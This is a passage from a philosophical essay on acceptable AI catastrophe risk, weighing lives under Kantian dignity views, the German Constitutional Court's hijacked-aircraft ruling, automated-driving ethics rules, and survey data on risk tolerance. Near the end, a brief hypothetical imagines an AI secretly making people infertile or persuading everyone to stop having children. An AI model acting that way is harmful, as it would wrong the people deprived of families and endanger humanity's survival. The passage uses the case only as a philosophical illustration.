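Laws increasingly require such frameworks, but they do not set a numerical limit on the acceptable probability of catastrophe. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, but they give no numerical probability. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lets developers define the level of systemic risk they will accept. In the release case, these rules would require the company to study the danger and write down its criteria, but would not determine whether a risk of 1 in 80,000 was too high.

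Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds that outsiders can check. For cyberattacks, they start with expected harm, multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success. In an invented example, 1,000 attempts with a 2% success rate and $10 million of damage per success would cause $200 million of expected harm. If an AI system raised the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the total would be $450 million, an increase of $250 million. They then adjust for how widely the developer makes the model available.

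This method avoids the problem of the pills, because expected harm adds up to the same total however finely one divides the outcomes. Its weakness is a lack of evidence. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber inputs as illustrative and say that the cyber calculation does not settle whether to release a model. For biological weapons they found too little evidence to support any number, and for AI that automates AI research they gave up on measuring harm and proposed a limit based on the rate of progress. If the evidence cannot support a number for biological weapons, it is hard to see how a company could show that the chance of human extinction was below 1 in a million.

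Many developers also judge their systems by marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that they choose different baselines. If the baseline includes the systems that rivals have already released, each new developer can say that its system adds almost no risk. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI takes other developers' behaviour into account in this way. This is reasonable for a company asking what difference its system will make, but if every company reasons this way, nobody is responsible for the total risk.

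One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), comes closer to Smith's normic rule. The developer considers only catastrophic outcomes for which it can identify a causal pathway, to avoid spreading its efforts over a wide range of theoretical risks. It therefore sets outcomes aside because it can't explain how they would happen, not because they are improbable. But a company may simply not have thought of a pathway, which is no evidence that the outcome would be abnormal.

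### The risks people say they would accept

In 2025, Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues surveyed 933 Australians about the AI risks they would tolerate. Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. By comparison, Bostrom's formula allows a 33% risk that everyone dies if success raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60. Those who refused were far more cautious, even though they were asked about catastrophe, not extinction.

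The question covered only one fixed bargain, so the answers cannot show where these people would set a limit. Someone who refuses a 1% risk might accept 0.01%, or might refuse any risk. The other half would not necessarily all accept 1%, since some of them may have been unsure.

In the same survey, 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. If the catastrophe killed everyone, this reduction in risk would save 360 million lives in expectation. At the present rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people will die over ten years. Counting only lives, the ten-year delay would be a mistake if AI could prevent more than about 58% of those deaths. Few people expect that much from medicine so soon, so the majority's answer is easy to defend by counting lives as well as on grounds of dignity.

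Noetel also reports that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the chance of dying is about 1 in 30 million per flight. He contrasts this with forecasters' estimates of a 2% to 12% risk of catastrophe by 2100. The aviation figure covers a single flight, while the forecasts cover decades. A person who took a flight every week for 75 years would run a total risk of about 1 in 7,700. The lowest forecast is still some 150 times higher, but the calculation shows how a risk that seems negligible on one flight grows with repetition.

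Polls about how dangerous AI is do not show how much danger people would accept. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 American adults that Public First ran for Politico in September 2026. In the survey, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. So 63% in total saw at least a moderate risk, but only 48% of respondents wanted to pause development. At least 15% therefore saw such a risk and did not favour a pause. They may have thought the benefits were worth the risk, doubted that a pause would work or not made up their minds.

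Even a large majority in favour of a release would not settle the matter for a Kantian. Someone who thinks flying is too dangerous can take a train, but nobody could opt out of the release. If the company went ahead at a risk of 1%, it would force half of those Australians into a bargain they had already refused, and their neighbours' willingness would not count as their consent.

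## Whether dignity permits saving the many over the few

Consent is not a problem in the grant case, since all 2,000 people would accept rescue and almost everyone on Earth would accept a lower risk of catastrophe. But the foundation can afford only one grant, and because both grants protect people, Kant's ban on putting a price on a person does not decide between them. On a stricter reading of "no equivalent", one person is not an equivalent for another either, and it is then unclear whether the foundation may compare 2,000 lives with 8,000 at all.

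### Hill, Cummiskey and Kerstein

Thomas Hill, an American Kantian, defends the strict reading, on which nobody may exchange dignity for anything, even other dignity. A farmer who swaps a horse for two better horses has lost nothing that matters, but if a captain lets one sailor drown to save five, the five do not make up for the one. The captain may still have chosen rightly, but he can't justify the choice to the sailor's widow by saying that five people are worth more than her husband.

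David Cummiskey starts from Kant's premises and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In outline, he argues:

1. Persons have an unconditional worth, which gives everyone a reason to protect them as well as a reason not to harm them.
2. All persons have this worth equally.
3. When someone cannot protect everyone, treating people as equals means protecting as many as possible.

Cummiskey calls the result Kantian consequentialism. He can agree with Hill that the five survivors do not replace the drowned sailor. But each of the five was irreplaceable too, and by his argument losing all five would have been worse than losing one.

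The first premise is the most open to attack. Bader, who thinks dignity is a status, allows that reading it as a value might support something close to Cummiskey's theory, but he denies that such a value could be the foundation of Kant's own ethics.

A reconciliation of Kant and utilitarianism need not involve counting lives. Sierra Vélez (2020), in *The Dignity of Persons*, argues that utilitarianism is consistent with Kantian dignity if we drop the idea that consequences determine whether an act is right. He also extends dignity to every sentient animal. It is hard to see how anyone could use this version of utilitarianism to choose between saving 2,000 people and saving 8,000.

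Samuel Kerstein takes a middle position. He thinks human worth is preeminent but not incomparable. A captain who agreed with him could say that saving five people is better than saving one and still refuse to put a price on any of them. But Kerstein gives up part of what makes Hill's view attractive. If saving five is better than saving one, the five seem to be more than an equivalent for the one, and Kerstein needs to explain why this comparison is harmless when a comparison with money is not. One possible answer is that comparing the five with the one only guides the choice of whom to help.

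### Choosing whom to rescue and killing to rescue

Suppose a flood has trapped five people on one roof and one person on another, and a boat has time to reach only one roof. In a second version, the boat can reach the five only by running over a swimmer. Saving the five leaves one person dead in both versions, but many people would do it only in the first.

The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that a rescuer with no special duty to anyone could toss a coin, which would give all six people on the roofs a 50% chance. Frances Kamm replies to this kind of argument without adding up human worth. One of the five balances the person on the other roof, so if nobody else were there, the choice would be a tie. But four more people are waiting, and a rescuer who still tosses a coin acts as though their presence made no difference. Someone who shares Hill's view can accept Kamm's argument, because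 a rescuer who follows it does not exchange one person for another.

Kamm's argument does not justify running over the swimmer, who is not competing for a place in the boat and would live if it never left the harbour. For Kant, the duty not to kill is strict and the duty to help is looser, so the five people's need for help does not balance the swimmer's claim not to be killed. Cummiskey's argument seems to imply that the pilot should run him over, because the swimmer's worth is the reason not to kill him and each of the five has the same worth. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject Cummiskey's first premise.

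Kant's ban on using people merely as means does not obviously protect the swimmer either. The pilot gains nothing from the swimmer's presence and would prefer an empty river. Someone who follows Kerstein in comparing numbers when deciding whom to rescue therefore needs a separate rule against killing people who are in the way.

### The grant case under each view

Cummiskey's argument favours the safety grant, which would protect an expected 8,000 people, compared with 2,000 for the other grant. The foundation cannot know how many people each grant will protect, so "as many as possible" has to mean as many as possible in expectation. People who weigh catastrophes in numbers already make this calculation, though Cummiskey's reason for counting is Kantian.

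The other views give less definite answers. Hill's view rules out one reason for choosing the safety grant, that 8,000 lives are worth more than 2,000. Kamm's argument, which solved the problem of the roofs, does not help here, because the claims are unequal. Choosing the safety grant would deprive each of the 2,000 people of an almost certain rescue, while choosing the rescue grant would deprive each of the 8 billion of a one-in-a-million chance of being saved. No claim to that small chance balances a claim to almost certain rescue, so comparing people one by one favours the rescue.

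A defender of the safety grant can reply that this measures people's claims too early, before the outcome is known. If the catastrophe happens and the grant would have prevented it, 8 billion people will each have lost a whole life, not a millionth of one. That is true, but only in one world in a million, and in all the others the rescue would have saved 2,000 people. To weigh that one world against the rest, the foundation has to multiply by a probability, which brings it back to comparing expected numbers of lives saved.

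On Kerstein's view, 8,000 people may count for more than 2,000 when all the outcomes are certain, and it is a fairly small step from there to comparing expected lives. But his cases concern people who all need a scarce resource and would be helped by it, so someone could accept his answer in those cases and still hesitate over a one-in-a-million chance.

The views differ more sharply if a grant involves killing. Suppose the safety research needed an experiment that would kill 1,000 people without their consent. The research would still save 7,000 lives in expectation, so Cummiskey's argument still seems to favour it. Kant's ban on using people merely as means applies directly here. A foundation could accept that ban and still count lives when choosing between two harmless grants.

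The cause of death gives the foundation no clear reason to prefer either grant, even if the 2,000 are dying of a disease and an AI catastrophe would violate dignity. Bader holds that an animal that kills a person does not infringe that person's dignity, because dignity governs how moral agents treat one another, and the same must be true of a virus. A company that recklessly released a lethal AI could infringe the victims' dignity. But the foundation does not infringe anyone's dignity by failing to stop the company, and Kant's rule does not require us to minimize infringements.

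### The German judgment on hijacked aircraft

A court has had to decide a case much like the swimmer's. On 5 January 2003, about sixteen months after the September 11 attacks, an armed man hijacked a small aircraft and circled over Frankfurt's banking district. He threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he was allowed to make a telephone call to the United States. The police evacuated the city centre. The hijacker turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed after getting his call.

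Germany then passed the Aviation Security Act of 11 January 2005. Section 14(3) let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances showed that someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could avert the danger. Pilots first had to try to warn and reroute the aircraft, and force it to land or fire warning shots if that could work. Only the defence minister, or a minister standing in for him, could give the order. Six people who flew often brought a complaint, because the law would have allowed the state to kill them as passengers.

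Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared the provision void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. Lepsius wrote in the *German Law Journal* that the ultimate question was whether security concerns may override the life of individuals. The court held that the state may not deliberately kill innocent passengers and crew, even to save people on the ground. It relied on the right to life together with Article 1 of the German constitution, which makes human dignity inviolable. The passengers are already helpless in the hands of the hijackers, and by shooting down the plane the state also treats them as objects, "killed as a means to save others".

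The judges rejected several arguments for the law:

- Passengers accept the risk when they board. The judges called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- The passengers will die anyway. A person's dignity does not depend on how long he has left to live. Officials on the ground would also rarely know that nobody could be saved.
- The passengers have become part of the weapon. This describes people as parts of a thing, which is just what dignity forbids.
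- The state must protect the people on the ground. It must, but only by means that the constitution allows, and the passengers have the same right to protection.

They also relied on evidence from associations of pilots and cabin crew. Fighter pilots can see little of what happens inside another aircraft, messages from the cabin are unreliable, and the situation may change within seconds. The minister might order the shot too early, based on a suspicion.

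The phrase "as a means" does not fit perfectly, because the passengers' deaths help nobody and the shot would work just as well if the cabin were empty. Like the swimmer, they are in the way. The judges describe something broader than Kant's example of the false promise. The state alone decides whether people will live when those people have done nothing and cannot escape. This also fairly describes the release case, where the company would decide for 8 billion people who cannot opt out. But the judges were ruling on a law that authorised deliberate killing, which the company does not intend, and they accepted that uncertain predictions are sometimes unavoidable in public security.

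The judges allowed a risk to bystanders to be weighed in each case, but not the practically certain death of innocent passengers. Debris from an aircraft carrying only attackers could still kill people below, but the judges did not think this made it wrong to authorise shooting it down. They required the minister to take the danger into account, and said that he should not order the shot if debris was certain to harm people in a densely populated area.

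The judges did not specify how many people on the ground would have died. By their reasoning, the state may not kill even one passenger to save 10,000 people, which fits Hill's view and conflicts with Cummiskey's. The judgment offers little guidance on rescues, however. The judges gave the state wide discretion in how it protects life, and a ministry's choice between the two grants seems to fall within that discretion, since neither grant kills anyone.

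The judges held that shooting down an aircraft with only attackers on board, or with nobody on board, would not violate human dignity. Attackers can turn away at any time, and holding them responsible for their choices respects them as persons. The law would have been proportionate in such cases, but it was still void because the federal government had no power to pass it. The judges read the constitution as letting the armed forces help in a disaster, but not with military weapons, and as requiring the whole cabinet to decide in emergencies affecting more than one of Germany's states. The ruling therefore left no valid law for shooting down even an aircraft full of attackers, though it did not rule out one with a different legal basis.

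The judges left two other questions undecided. One was how the criminal law should treat someone who shot down a passenger aircraft anyway. The other was whether citizens might have a duty to give up their lives when this is the only way to save the community and its legal order from destruction. They did not need to answer the second question, because even politically motivated hijackings of the kind the law covered did not threaten the existence of the state. An AI catastrophe would, so anyone who cites the judgment as forbidding every sacrifice to prevent one goes further than the judges did.

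### Germany's rules for automated driving

Eleven years later, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving faced the same problem in the design of machines. Its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, car executives and a Catholic auxiliary bishop. Its chairman, Udo Di Fabio, was a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017, and the German government adopted an action plan for them on 23 August, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

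Rule 7 ranks people above things, a lexical ranking like Smith's. If a crash is unavoidable, the car must accept damage to property or animals when this can prevent injury to a person. The commission was more cautious about weighing people against each other. Under Rule 8, nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question, because the choice depends on the actual situation. A human driver who killed one person to save several would be acting unlawfully but might not be culpable. The constitutional judges had left a similar question open for anyone who shot down an aircraft.

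Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but its next sentence states that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". At first these two sentences seem to contradict each other.

Respecting dignity and counting lives are easier to reconcile if we ask when the decision is made and whom it affects. Suppose a manufacturer can choose between two braking systems, and the better one would cut the number of injured pedestrians from 100 a year to 60. Nobody knows who those pedestrians will be, and the better system makes every pedestrian safer, so choosing it sacrifices no one. But a car that swerves away from five people and kills a sixth, who was standing safely on the pavement, has killed someone who would otherwise have been unhurt.

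But suppose engineers program every car to swerve towards one person instead of five, and each of us is equally likely to be any of the six. Our chance of being killed is one in six with the program and five in six without it. Everyone would be safer with the program, so a rule that approved whatever lowers each person's risk in advance would also approve offsetting. The commission's ban needs another basis, such as the pavement walker's claim not to be killed for the others' benefit. The last sentence of Rule 9 provides one by forbidding those who create the risks of traffic to sacrifice people who are not involved.

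Like better brakes, the safety grant lowers everyone's risk a little and singles out nobody for harm. But funding the grant means not saving 2,000 people who would otherwise die. Choosing better brakes over worse ones involves no such tradeoff, so a rule written for brakes cannot settle whether to fund the grant.

Under Rule 2, licensing automated systems is justifiable only if it promises to reduce harm compared with human driving. If regulators applied the same test to releasing the company's AI, they would weigh the deaths it was expected to cause against those it would prevent, and the trillion dollars would not count. The commission accepts unavoidable risks when the overall balance is clearly positive, so an AI that prevented far more deaths than it was expected to cause might pass. An AI that only made money would fail if holding it back was safe.

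### How people react to the comparison

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, the psychologists Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance" and therefore refuses to compare with ordinary goods. They call an exchange of a sacred value for an ordinary one, such as a life for money, a taboo trade-off. They call a choice between two sacred values, such as one life or another, a tragic trade-off.

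In their first experiment, 127 students from political groups at a university judged a list of transactions. Some were routine, such as paying a house cleaner, and others were taboo, such as selling votes, body organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, average outrage was 2.68 at the routine transactions and 4.48 at the taboo ones. Libertarians showed little outrage at either kind.

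In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who manages a hospital and has to decide whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a new liver. In the taboo version, the operation would cost $1 million that the hospital could spend on equipment and on higher salaries to attract good doctors. In the tragic version there was only one liver, and a six-year-old boy needed it just as badly. Tetlock and colleagues also varied whether Robert decided quickly or after long thought, and whether he saved Johnny, which made eight versions in all. Each participant read one of them and then rated Robert's decision. These are the average levels of outrage, again from 1 to 7:

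| Robert's decision | Johnny or $1 million | Johnny or another boy |
|---|---|---|
| He saved Johnny | 2.45 | 3.72 |
| He chose the alternative | 5.41 | 3.81 |
| He decided quickly | 3.23 | 4.37 |
| He decided after long thought | 4.48 | 3.18 |

Readers judged Robert more harshly for thinking a long time when he was choosing between a child and money, but less harshly when he was choosing between two children. Their outrage was lowest, at 1.51, when he quickly chose Johnny over the money, and was 3.43 when he made the same choice after long thought. Readers of the taboo version, where the choice involved money, were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign (4.88 against 4.06). Tetlock and colleagues interpret this as the readers' wish to cleanse themselves after merely thinking about the exchange.

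This is close to Velleman's view that a mother wrongs her son by starting to work out a price for him. People seem to object to the weighing as well as to its result, and a company that published its figure of $10 million per life should expect the same reaction, even if it then held the AI back. The results also suggest that people do not object in the same way to weighing one person against another. But the tragic version set one boy against another, so it doesn't show whether people think five should outweigh one.

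None of this settles whether Robert would be wrong to keep the money. Outrage at him might be a correct perception that he has insulted Johnny, or it might be a habit that makes hospitals spend badly. The hospital's million could pay for equipment and doctors that save other children, but the experimenters described it as money for "other hospital needs". If they had mentioned two girls who would die without the new equipment, the taboo choice would have become a tragic one. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. Redescribing a trade-off can show people what is at stake, but it can also hide a bribe.

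People may also not fully mean it when they call a value absolute. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked people to think of counterexamples to their own absolute commitments, and this had some effect on how absolute those commitments remained. Tetlock and colleagues warn that a community may declare a value infinite but not act accordingly. Still, even perfect consistency would not prove a moral claim, and the libertarians' calm about selling organs does not disprove one.

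### People who may never exist

Every person discussed so far, from Johnny to the passengers, already exists. Those who count the 10¹⁶ possible future lives include people who will never exist if humanity dies out. Kant and the Church both describe dignity in terms that seem to exclude these people. Kant argues that a rational being "exists as an end in itself". The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith says that a person has ontological dignity simply because he or she "exists and is willed, created, and loved by God", and that each individual has it "from the beginning of his or her existence". This includes unborn children but not people who have yet to be conceived.

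Even if God already wills and loves the people who will live in a thousand years, as a believer might answer, his plans are a poor basis for claiming that a particular unconceived person has dignity now. Existence comes first in the Dicastery's phrase, and we cannot say which possible people God has willed. If humanity dies out, a believer may conclude that he willed none of those who would have come later.

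Someone who believes in dignity has good reason not to treat it as a ground for creating people. If the great worth of persons were a reason to make more of them, dignity would be something to produce, and people would be replaceable. Suppose an AI catastrophe killed 4 billion people and the survivors had enough children to bring the population back to 8 billion. As many persons with dignity would exist as before, so on this view the births would make up for the deaths. Kant denies this when he says that a person has no equivalent.

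Cummiskey's argument faces this problem, because the reasoning that leads from respecting persons to protecting as many as possible could also lead to creating as many as possible. He could reply that only existing persons give us reasons. That seems right, but it moves him closer to Bader, for whom a person is someone already there when we act, and it makes it harder to explain why the reasons come from an amount of worth.

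If an AI persuaded every couple on Earth, by honest argument, to have no children, humanity would die out in about a century without the AI killing anyone. If the AI had secretly made people infertile instead, it would have wronged everyone who wanted a family. When it only persuades people honestly, it is hard to find anyone whose dignity it has violated. Riedener would still object that humanity had abandoned its natural ends, and many people would feel that something terrible had happened.

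People who will exist whatever we do are a different matter. Everyone under 30 in 2060 has yet to be born. If a company installs a system in 2026 with a flaw that makes it kill millions of people in 2060, its victims will have dignity when they die, and the company will have killed them just as if they had been alive when it made the mistake. The company therefore has a duty now, even if its victims don't yet have dignity. So the foundation may count people who will be born before the catastrophe among those its safety grant would protect.

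One complication is that our choices affect who will be born. If a government delays AI for ten years, people will take different jobs, meet different partners and have different children. Someone born in 2040 because a company released its AI cannot easily complain that the release made her worse off, because without it she would not exist. Even if the AI kills her at 20, her life may have been worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

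The status reading of dignity handles this better than a harm-based account does. We can have a duty not to build a system that will kill people without knowing who they are or showing that they would otherwise have lived longer. A man who leaves a loaded gun in a playground wrongs whichever child picks it up, even if that child's parents first met at the playground. In the same way, the company has a duty not to leave a lethal system running, and it owes this duty to whoever is alive in 2060 but not to people who will never exist.
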